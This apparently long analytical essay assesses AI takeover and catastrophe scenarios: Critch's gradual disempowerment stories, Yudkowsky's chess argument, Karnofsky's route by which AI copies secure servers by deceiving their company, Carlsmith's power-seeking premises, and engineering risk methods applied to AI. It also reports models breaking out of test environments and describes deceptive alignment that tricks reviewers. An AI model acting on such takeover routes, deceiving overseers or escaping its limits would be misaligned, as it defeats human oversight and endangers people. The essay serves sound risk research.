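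Still, eight chains for 95 scenarios must leave out many differences. A single chain for takeovers by several AI systems would have to cover both the flash economy, which takes a few years at most, and its slower version, which would give governments much more time to respond. A safeguard that suits the general chain might come too late for some of the scenarios it covers.

### Why the number of scenarios is not a measure of likelihood

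The reviewers warn that the number of scenarios in a family does not indicate how likely the family is. The count depends on how finely writers divide a subject. Critch invented both the flash economy and the production web, which differ mainly in speed. A third version at an intermediate speed would have enlarged the family without changing the danger.

A family with many scenarios can be less likely than a family with only one. The probability of a family is the sum of the probabilities of its scenarios if they are mutually exclusive, and less than the sum if they overlap. If one family has 60 scenarios with a probability of 0.01 per cent each, its total probability is at most 0.6 per cent. A family with a single scenario that has a probability of 2 per cent is more than three times as likely. Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more convincing, but it can only lower the scenario's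 probability, because every added detail is something else that has to happen.

The choice of sources also affects which scenarios a catalogue includes. Contributors to the Alignment Forum write mostly about AI systems with the wrong goals, so a search that includes the site will probably find more AI takeover scenarios than a search of journals on war or dictatorship. Repetition in journals does not add much evidence either, because papers that share an untested assumption, like catalogues that copy one another, are not independent. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. A summary of their work, Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), describes a fragmented debate with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of tipping points.

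Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* rates each of its scenarios separately for likelihood and for the chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe if it happened. It calls the accompanying stories speculative. The ratings are judgements and may be wrong, but they let a reader distinguish a scenario rated likely but survivable from one rated very unlikely but fatal.

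### The dispute over gradual scenarios

Missing steps are a particular problem in gradual scenarios. A sudden takeover might need only a system powerful enough to overcome resistance before people can organise, but a gradual one has to continue for years while voters, courts, unions and armies could all try to stop it. A scenario described only as one where AI systems "gain influence" leaves out the social mechanisms that would make those groups fail, or never try. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that people who delegate decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the ability to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement.

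Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide shows what specifying a causal pathway to harm involves. It begins with language models handling business correspondence in 2026. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, and many people come to see them as friends. The robots, some of them trained to argue for their own sentience, gain legal rights in more and more places. AI advisers to politicians later become politicians. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do nearly all the work and most of the buying. People become a minority of voters, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and protests fail because the protesters no longer have economic or political power.

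This scenario is much better than "AI gains influence", because a critic can dispute particular steps. The weakest step is probably giving robots the vote, since people would have to do it while they were still a majority, knowing that robots could be manufactured in any number. The end of farming is also doubtful, since governments already protect farms that would not survive on profit alone. And for almost everyone to die, these things would have to happen nearly everywhere. One large country that kept its farmland and refused to enfranchise robots could feed its own population, so the scenario also needs an account of how other countries' machines would overcome it.

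The best reply is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, people lose their bargaining power along with their income. A strike has no effect on a factory without workers, and a government that taxes machines has less to fear from angry citizens. Losses in one area can also make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, companies with more money can buy more political influence. Competition discourages any one country from holding back on AI, since it may fall behind its rivals.

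The reply supplies a social mechanism that explains why ordinary resistance might weaken just when people needed it most. It is less convincing about how far the process would go. Pensioners do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments protect their incomes. Formal rights can therefore outlast economic usefulness, at least for a time and while pensioners have relatives who work. But the example cannot show what would happen in a society where almost no one was economically necessary, because nobody has observed one.

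*What failure looks like is not an existential risk* makes a different objection to Christiano's scenarios. AI systems would have interests as diverse as people's, so if one group of them tried to disempower humanity, human-led teams and many AI-led ones would probably resist. This is a serious problem for scenarios in which many systems cooperate to seize power, but less so for the starvation story, in which nobody is trying to take over and each sale of farmland is an ordinary transaction. The post argues that diverse teams would also try to prevent extinction from happening as a side effect, but it accepts that the danger remains if AI-led teams become far more powerful than the rest. It prefers a partial ban on particular uses of AI, which would have to pass while people still had the votes.

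## Why it is hard to say how an unprecedented system would cause harm

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources".

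Many readers wanted to know how this would kill anyone. The next day Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave two broad answers: people might use powerful AI as a weapon, or they might lose control of it. Steinberg, a Chicago newspaper columnist, asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which answered that an AI pursuing a goal "neutralizes" any person in its way. In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, he replied, "Again, how?" Coxon seems to have agreed that something was missing, as ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes him as writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

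The size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew only 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg mentions the "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Specialists' opinions are better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but a percentage does not explain how extinction would happen either.

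### The chess argument

The best-known reply is that nobody should expect to be able to say how the harm would happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, makes this argument with Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. "I can't predict exactly how you'll lose to Stockfish," he says in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, but he can predict who will win. Anyone who could foresee all of Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, explains how a person can be sure of the result without knowing the moves. The rules determine every possible game, but nobody can work through them all, and a stronger player sees more of the consequences than a weaker one.

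The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A much stronger player beats a weaker one with moves that the weaker player cannot foresee.
2. Future AI systems may be as superior to humanity in the real world as Stockfish is to a person at chess.
3. Those systems may be in conflict with people.
4. Therefore people might well lose, and their inability to name the winning moves is only weak evidence that they are safe.

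A short calculation shows how weak. Suppose somebody starts with a 20 per cent chance that AI could defeat humanity, and then learns that nobody has managed to describe a working route. If AI could not defeat humanity, there would be no working route, so this failure would be certain. If AI could, the failure would have some probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the revised chance that AI could defeat humanity is:

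0.2*q* / (0.2*q* + 0.8)

If a superior AI would mostly win by moves people can't foresee, *q* might be 0.8, and the chance falls only from 20 to 17 per cent. If working routes to harm would be easy to spot, *q* might be 0.2, and the chance falls from 20 to 5 per cent.

In the same formula, *q* cannot exceed 1, so failing to find a route can never raise the chance above the original 20 per cent. The chess argument gives people a reason not to be much reassured by that failure, but the case for danger has to come from the second and third premises.

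### How far the world resembles chess

Chess players can predict the winner confidently because they have a measure of skill, the Elo rating. A player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal gives estimated ratings of 3549 for Stockfish 14 and 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. The 696-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.8 per cent.

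Elo ratings summarise the results of past games. No such scale exists for taking power from governments, and humanity has never fought a superhuman opponent for control of the world. Ratings can also mislead when the gap is very large. The formula gives titotal a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but titotal thinks the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. Accidents of that kind would also affect a struggle between AI systems and people.

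*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists further differences between chess and real conflicts. Chess players see the whole board, while a general sees only part of the battlefield. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it had to defeat. The rules of chess are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, but the review argues that living organisms and elections are too complex for anyone to predict by thought alone. Even a brilliant AI would therefore have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

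But the openness of the real world also helps the stronger side, because the weaker side, unlike a chess player, does not know all the rules. Yudkowsky has compared the problem to sending the design of an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. The cold air would surprise the people who built it, because they would not know the physical law that produces it.

Physical work is another constraint. The programmer George Hotz, whose company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that making a chip takes three months and cheap shipping from China takes three weeks, however intelligent the customer is. The physicist Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios tend to devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and "two or three vague paragraphs"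 to the killing. Kaveh expects the plans to fail at that stage, because moving enough material takes a long time and somebody would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

These constraints are a good objection to stories in which AI overwhelms the world in days. They are less of an obstacle to a system that can wait, since a three-month production time only delays it by three months if nobody intervenes. Its success would then depend on whether it could hide its intentions for that long, which has little to do with how chips are made.

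Understanding AI's review also suggests a defence. Someone playing Stockfish can run a second copy and follow its advice, which gives an even chance of winning. People facing a rogue AI could likewise consult rival systems. This would help a great deal if the rivals were nearly as capable and gave honest advice, but much less if similar training had given all the leading systems similar faults.

Defenders of the second premise can at least point out that an AI does not have to be better than people at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish wrongly evaluates as winning, though Stockfish still beats every human.

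The third premise has no equivalent in chess, where the rules put the players in conflict, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument for it. Their main principle, as quoted in Lawfare, is that a mind which "is being trained to succeed" is also "being trained to want". Stockfish protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and they expect that AI agents trained to complete tasks will pursue their goals just as persistently. But Stockfish's persistence is limited to the board, and it has never prevented anyone from switching off the computer. Persistence alone therefore does not put a system in conflict with people.

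Huamani reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents show that AI agents can get past the limits placed on them, though a conflict with humanity would require much more.

The chess argument would become unfalsifiable if its supporters took every missing mechanism as a sign of a superior opponent. By that reasoning, people should also fear hostile aliens, whose weapons nobody can describe either. Testing the second and third premises separately would avoid this problem. Researchers could have AI agents compete in simulated markets or war games where the less capable side starts with more money and better information. If the more capable agents kept losing, the comparison with Stockfish would look much weaker.

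### The lower-bound reply

Another reply accepts the demand for a mechanism and tries to meet it. If one known route would succeed with probability *p*, then the probability that some route would succeed is at least *p*, whatever else a cleverer system might invent. Holden Karnofsky takes this approach in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AI systems are only about as capable as people and use means that people already understand:

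1. A company trains an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely. Karnofsky's example puts this around 2036.
2. Training the AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the company can use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and their number may grow into the billions.
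4. Some of them secure property and servers that people cannot easily shut down, perhaps by recruiting human allies or by deceiving the company that runs them.
5. From there they acquire enough weapons, or enough control over other people's equipment, to defeat everyone else.

This answers one objection to the chess argument. The AI systems no longer start with few resources, because people have given them computers, money and perhaps robots in order to make a profit.

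But Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reason for other essays. So the lower bound applies to what AI could do if it tried:

P(defeat) ≥ P(coordinated attempt) × P(success by known means, given the attempt)

If the chance of an attempt were 5 per cent and the chance of success 40 per cent, the risk would be at least 2 per cent. Without an estimate of the chance of an attempt, the lower bound on the risk could be as low as zero.

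The fourth step is probably the hardest. Karnofsky concedes that the possibility of shutdown would make things harder for the AI systems, and he expects some systems to misbehave early on. He doubts that these warnings would be enough, because people in revolutions also go from "not fighting" to "fighting" quickly once they see a chance of success. That is true, but governments have also stopped many uprisings after a few arrests. The fifth step involves factories and supply chains, so Hotz and Kaveh's objections fully apply to it.

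Naming a route to harm lets somebody check it. ABC News describes a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND that examined whether AI could bring about the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers concluded that it could not "at present", because command and control systems have strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch. The finding rules out one route, and only for now, but it also identifies a decision that governments should avoid.

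### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) also includes the reasons why AI systems might turn against people. He considers systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring significant power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware".

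Carlsmith then gives six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
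| 4. Some deployed systems seek power with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. He wrote the report while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later left for Anthropic, where he works on the character of its models.

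The premises make it easy to see how a change of opinion would affect the estimate. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, but keeps Carlsmith's other original figures, would get 7.9 per cent. Someone who doubled only the third figure, to 80 per cent, would get about 10 per cent. In a forum discussion, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith explains that trying low and high figures for the premises gave results from about 0.1 to 40 per cent. His own best estimate varied between about 1 and 10 per cent, partly with his mood.

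The mechanism is missing mostly from the fifth premise, where Carlsmith considers whether people would correct the problem but does not describe a particular takeover. Early failures might alert them, but competition could push developers to take risks anyway, and some systems might behave well for years after deployment because openly seeking power was not yet worth the danger. He admits that such situations are "difficult to analyze in any detail", because they involve so many actors and feedback loops. The 40 per cent he assigns to this premise is therefore a judgement about how well societies respond to trouble, and it does not describe how humanity would lose.

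The other premises are more specific. Carlsmith gives the second a 20 per cent chance of being false because companies might do most of their work with collections of specialised systems that do no strategic planning. The next few years should provide evidence on whether companies will do this, and assessing that evidence does not require predicting how a system more capable than humans would act against them.

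### Two biases in staged arguments

Critics of Carlsmith's method say that splitting a claim into stages makes the final probability too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith acknowledges three ways it could happen.

One difficulty is that people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If a cautious person never assigns any premise more than 90 per cent, a conclusion that needs six premises can reach at most 53 per cent (0.9⁶), and one that needs twelve at most 28 per cent. The number of premises depends partly on how a writer chooses to divide the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, includes AI systems' awareness of their own situation as a separate precondition.

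People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, testing and regulation have failed badly. Someone who estimates the probability of the fifth premise while picturing today's world will probably be too optimistic about people's ability to correct the problem.

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous APS system out of curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound. In the forum discussion, he doubts that such cases make up more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double his figure.

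Reluctance to assign high probabilities can bias a risk estimate downwards or upwards, depending on whether the analyst lists what has to go wrong or what has to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's stages describe what has to go wrong, when one could equally list what has to go right to reach a lasting state of safety. If six things had to go right and a cautious person gave each at most 90 per cent, the chance of safety would be at most 53 per cent, and the chance of failure at least 47 per cent. Partly to counter this bias, Carlsmith included an appendix with versions of the argument that use fewer premises and versions phrased in terms of things going well.

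The opposite danger is that added detail makes a story more convincing, although it can only lower the story's probability. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. "AI systems take over a country" may sound far-fetched, while "AI systems running a country's power grid blackmail its ministers during a war and take over" sounds like something that could happen. Splitting the story into stages counters this by making people consider the power grid, the war and the blackmail one at a time. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft notes that good forecasters often do this with political questions, and that it tends to lower their estimates because people overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

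A list of many possible routes to harm can also make harm seem more likely than it is. Readers who find each of ten routes plausible may conclude that at least one must work, even though all ten may depend on the same doubtful assumption.

The method alone doesn't show whether a staged estimate is too high or too low, and the choice of method can affect the result more than the evidence does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, which uses eleven stages, reports that most of the rise since an earlier estimate came from changing the model. It is hard to trust two decimal places in an estimate that depends this much on the model.

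Stages, like the chains of events in the 2026 review of 95 scenarios, are more useful for finding out where people disagree. Carlsmith says finding these disagreements was his main aim, and it does not require the product of the stages' probabilities to be accurate.

### The sceptics' objections

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, and an astronomer can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact from well-tested theory. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory, so they rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether their judgement is any good at events this rare. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance of catastrophe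 at 10 to 20 per cent, but Scribner reports that he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Carlsmith answers that vague phrases such as "significant risk" are worse than numerical estimates, and that people's actions express bets about the future whether or not they state a number. This is a fair defence of writing numbers down, but it does not justify basing a law on them, since a policy that makes sense if the risk is 40 per cent may be absurd if it is 0.1 per cent, and Carlsmith's range includes both. A government could still act on individual steps, for example by keeping AI out of nuclear command, without settling on an overall probability.

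The philosopher David Thorstad objects that arguments for existential risk often lack detail where they most need it. AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* gives the shortage of plausible, concrete scenarios as a general counterargument, and adds that extinction is rare enough that its starting probability should be low and the burden of proof high.

The chess argument partly answers Thorstad's demand for detail. People need not say exactly what a superior AI would do in a final conflict, the stage roughly covered by Carlsmith's fifth premise. But they still need to explain why the conflict would arise, because that depends on how companies train and deploy their systems, which people can study today. Thorstad's demand is therefore hard to refuse for the third and fourth premises.

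Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found many unsupported claims. More fundamentally, they argue that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven, and that researchers can only assess how plausible they are. So they looked for the assumptions that make these futures seem plausible. Many papers define AI by comparison with people and treat the two as rivals. In others, the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, and according to one of these, AI will develop motives once it is aware of its "own mortality". Few discuss the infrastructure, companies and politics that any powerful AI would depend on.

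This is a good criticism of those papers, but it does not apply to some of the better arguments. Carlsmith's APS systems need to plan, and Karnofsky's systems need to work and coordinate, but neither has to be conscious. Bareis and colleagues searched only two databases of academic publications, Scopus and Web of Science, because they expected the indexed journals to have higher standards. They acknowledge that most of the debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries.

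Bareis and colleagues' point about proof is also a weaker objection to claims about single steps than to claims about whole futures. Nobody can show in advance whether humanity will lose control of AI in 2050, but a tester can find out whether a present model tries to copy itself to another computer. Bareis and colleagues themselves recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to the conditions that would have to exist first, and a good threat model does much the same.

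Other sceptics question motives. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told the Associated Press that doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading companies to recruit. They may well help with recruiting, and a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but that interest does not show which step of the argument is wrong.

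### The publication problem

Some authors could give more detail than they do. A threat model of misuse is most useful to a tester when it identifies the step that is hardest for an attacker and explains how AI would make it easier, but an attacker would want the same information. Publishing every step of the wrong-dose case, by contrast, would help parents and pharmacists and be of little use to anyone else.

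In biology, the two uses can be hard to separate. ABC News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a research proposal about mutations that would make the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya progressively more harmful. Anthropic said that such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. An analyst measuring how much an AI system helps with such work might have to ask it very similar questions, and a full report of the answers would be dangerous for the same reason.

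Computer security has a partial solution. A researcher who discovers a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes the details after a repair is available. This works because the maker can often repair the flaw within weeks. Nobody can repair people's vulnerability to a new virus that quickly, so the details might have to stay secret for many years.

Authors can publish the general stages and show the rest to a few trusted reviewers. As ABC News summarises it, the RAND report's scenario for a biological attack gives only general stages, in which people create a new pathogen in a laboratory and take it to several places, and it spreads through the population. These stages show that people, not an autonomous AI, would be in charge, and that somebody could intervene before the release. They do not show how difficult each stage is or how much AI would help, which is what a sceptic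 most wants to know.

Outsiders cannot tell whether an author who withholds a mechanism actually has one. Secrecy can protect the public, but it can also shield a weak argument from criticism. Independent specialists could help by reading the full version and publishing their assessment of each stage of the pathway, including any disagreements, without the technical details. There is much less reason to withhold details from scenarios about gradual disempowerment, since an account of how people would lose their farmland or their votes contains little that a terrorist could use.

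## Methods for tracing a pathway from hazard to harm

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft have standard ways of working out the steps between a hazard and a harm, and AI researchers have begun to borrow them. An event tree works forwards from a first mishap, and a fault tree works backwards from the harm. Failure mode and effects analysis goes through a system part by part. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers the people, rules and machines that should keep a system safe, and how decisions by those people or machines could make it unsafe.

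All four methods can be applied to one invented case. A hospital uses an AI model to rate how urgently each arriving patient needs a doctor. The supplier updates the model every month, and one update in ten makes it worse at recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A week after each update, an auditor compares a sample of ratings with the patients' final diagnoses. If the auditor finds a fault, the hospital goes back to the previous version. A clinician also sees every rating and can overrule it.

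### Event trees

To build an event tree, an analyst picks an initiating event and lists the safeguards in the order in which they would act. At each safeguard, the tree splits into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Here the initiating event is a bad update. Suppose that the auditor misses the fault 30 per cent of the time, and that the clinician accepts a rating that is too low 20 per cent of the time. For a patient with sepsis who arrives after the audit, there are four paths:

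| Update | Audit | Clinician | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (0.9) | – | – | No harm | 0.9 |
| Bad (0.1) | Finds the fault (0.7) | – | Old version returns in time | 0.07 |
| Bad (0.1) | Misses it (0.3) | Corrects the rating (0.8) | Patient gets treatment in time | 0.024 |
| Bad (0.1) | Misses it (0.3) | Accepts the rating (0.2) | Patient waits too long | 0.006 |

The probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or six in a thousand. The order of the branches matters because a patient who arrives in the first week, before the audit, has only the clinician as protection. For that patient the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, more than three times as high. The hospital might therefore gain more from doing the audit earlier than from improving it.

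Splitting every safeguard into a success branch and a failure branch is crude because it leaves out partial successes, such as when a clinician moves a patient up the queue but not far enough.

### Fault trees

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), explains the opposite approach, in which the analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the "top event", and looks for its immediate causes. Gates join the causes. Below an AND gate, every cause must occur, while below an OR gate any one of them is enough. The analyst then looks for the causes of each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events that need no further explanation.

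Looking for the reasons why each safeguard might fail can reveal causes that the event tree left out. Suppose that in one month out of twenty, the hospital is so short of staff that nobody carries out the audit and clinicians have no time to check the ratings. In words, the fault tree is:

- **Top event: a patient with sepsis waits too long** (AND gate: all three of the following)
  - The update is bad: *U*, probability 0.1
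  - The audit does not find the fault (OR gate: either of the following)
    - The sample misses the affected patients: *M*, 0.3
    - The hospital is short of staff: *S*, 0.05
  - The clinician does not correct the rating (OR gate: either of the following)
    - The clinician trusts the rating: *T*, 0.2
    - The hospital is short of staff: *S*, 0.05

Staff shortage appears under both safeguards, which allows the analyst to simplify the logic:

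Harm = *U* AND (*M* OR *S*) AND (*T* OR *S*) = *U* AND (*S* OR (*M* AND *T*))

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One is a bad update with a staff shortage, and the other is a bad update with an unlucky sample and a trusting clinician. As few as two failures can therefore cause harm, although the hospital thought it had two safeguards between a bad update and a patient.

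Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets. Here that gives (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.011. The exact figure is 0.0107, because the sum double-counts the cases in which all four things go wrong. Both figures are nearly double the 0.006 from the event tree, which left out the shortage. The shortage is a common-cause failure, like the cable fire at Browns Ferry.

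Stamatelatos and colleagues also recommend calculating how much each basic event matters. Eliminating staff shortages would lower the probability of harm from 0.0107 to 0.006, and training clinicians never to trust a rating blindly would lower it to 0.005, so the two events are about equally important on this measure. But in a month when a shortage is certain, the probability rises to 0.1, whereas if blind trust were certain, it would rise only to about 0.034. It would therefore be sensible for a hospital to refuse updates during a winter staffing crisis.

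The manual warns that a fault tree "is not a model of all possible system failures". The tree covers only faults that contribute to one top event and that the analyst considers realistic, so it can omit whole branches.

Fault trees and event trees work well together. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear power and aviation use event trees to set out the sequence of an accident and fault trees to explain how things fail along the way. A "bow-tie" diagram puts a single critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right.

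### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the parts of a system and the ways in which each could fail, with the cause, the effect and a possible remedy. An extended version also ranks the failures. According to Touzet and colleagues, the ranking can combine severity, likelihood and the chance of detection into a single "risk priority number". Here are three rows for the hospital, with invented scores from 1 to 10:

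| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Underrates sepsis | Patient waits too long | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Screen | Goes blank | Staff rate patients themselves | 3 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Audit | Sample misses sepsis cases | Faulty version stays in use | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |

The exercise helps direct attention. The blank screen would produce the most complaints, but the audit sample deserves more work. The products of the scores are less meaningful than they look, because a severity of 8 is not measurably twice a severity of 4.

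FMEA also deals with one failure at a time, so the table does not show that two safeguards could fail together. The staff shortage has no row because it is not a part of the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues devote a section of their manual to explaining that FMEAs cannot be combined to make a fault tree.

Another weakness is that a high score does not show whether the failure would occur. In their AI example, Touzet and colleagues analyse the training that should align a model with its developers' aims. The failure is "deceptive alignment", which arises because the training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers. They rate this as catastrophic, fairly unlikely and extremely hard to detect, and conclude that the resulting score justifies a large investment in further analysis. It may well do so, but anyone can produce a high score by imagining a failure that is catastrophic and undetectable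 by definition.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

The methods above mostly trace accidents to something that failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every part did what its designers intended. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, sensors on them produced false signals. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company fitted cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled the cars while they were on ferries, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

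Leveson and Thomas argue that the traditional methods require parts to operate independently, to behave the same way alone as they do together, and to have no feedback loops between them. STPA instead treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as the death of a patient. Then identify states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as a seriously ill patient waiting longer than is safe. Leveson and Thomas call these states "hazards", which is narrower than the usual meaning of a source of harm.
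2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what information comes back. In the hospital, the auditor reports to a manager, and the manager can order the old version back.
3. For each command, look for ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four: nobody gives a command that safety requires, somebody gives an unsafe one, a command comes too early or too late, or it stops too soon or continues too long.
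4. Work out why each unsafe command might happen.

Applied to the manager's order to restore the old version, steps 3 and 4 might give:

| Unsafe command | Possible reason |
|---|---|
| The manager never gives the order | The auditor's report goes to the supplier by mistake |
| The manager gives it when it is unsafe | The old version cannot read the hospital's new admission forms |
| The order comes too late | The committee that approves changes meets once a month |
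| The order stops having effect too soon | An automatic installer puts the bad update back overnight |

Both trees omitted all of this because they counted the fault as fixed once it was found. If one order in five came too late, the event tree's probability of harm would rise by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0028, an increase of nearly half.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, so their claim deserves some caution. An analyst who had thought of the committee could have added it to the fault tree, but STPA's advantage is that it prompts analysts to consider the committee in the first place.

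It is also debatable whether STPA takes little effort. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how STPA could apply to a municipal algorithm that decides who is eligible for welfare benefits. The loss to prevent is a wrongful denial, which could happen if the model made an error and an overworked official failed to intervene. The researchers considered the full method so complex that they asked participants only to help map the system, and did the rest themselves.

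The first step can also be harder for AI than for aircraft. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. People may disagree about whether a triage model has caused a loss when it puts a young patient ahead of an equally ill old one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises the concern that translating social and ethical harms into the language of safety engineering could narrow how people understand them.

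### Adapting the methods to advanced AI

Touzet and colleagues apply each technique to advanced AI:

| Method | Starting point | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The harm | AI-made disinformation destabilises an election |
| Event tree | A first mishap | A developer releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes |
| FMEA | One component | Alignment training rewards a model for tricking reviewers |
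| Bow-tie | A critical event | People lose control of a powerful AI agent |
| STPA | The control structure | An automated checker approves a disguised request for dangerous biological instructions while the human override is delayed |

The routes to harm in the fault tree depend on how its AND and OR gates are grouped. Touzet and colleagues join the causes as convincing fakes AND failed oversight OR targeted delivery OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. Taken literally, this means amplification alone would be enough to cause the harm, even with no fakes to amplify. They presumably mean fakes AND failed oversight AND (targeting OR amplification). Better detection of fakes would then block every route in the tree, whereas on the literal reading it would block only one.

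In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that component-based trees can work for AI without changes. An engineer assessing a power grid can list the generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in ways that its designers never considered.

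Jackson and colleagues index hazards by "aspects" of the system. The four main groups are capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what the system's tools and access allow it to do) and impact domains. Assessors consider how each aspect could cause harm, either because the system does something too well or because it does it badly. For a medical triage model, one affordance might be permission to reorder the queue without a clinician's approval.

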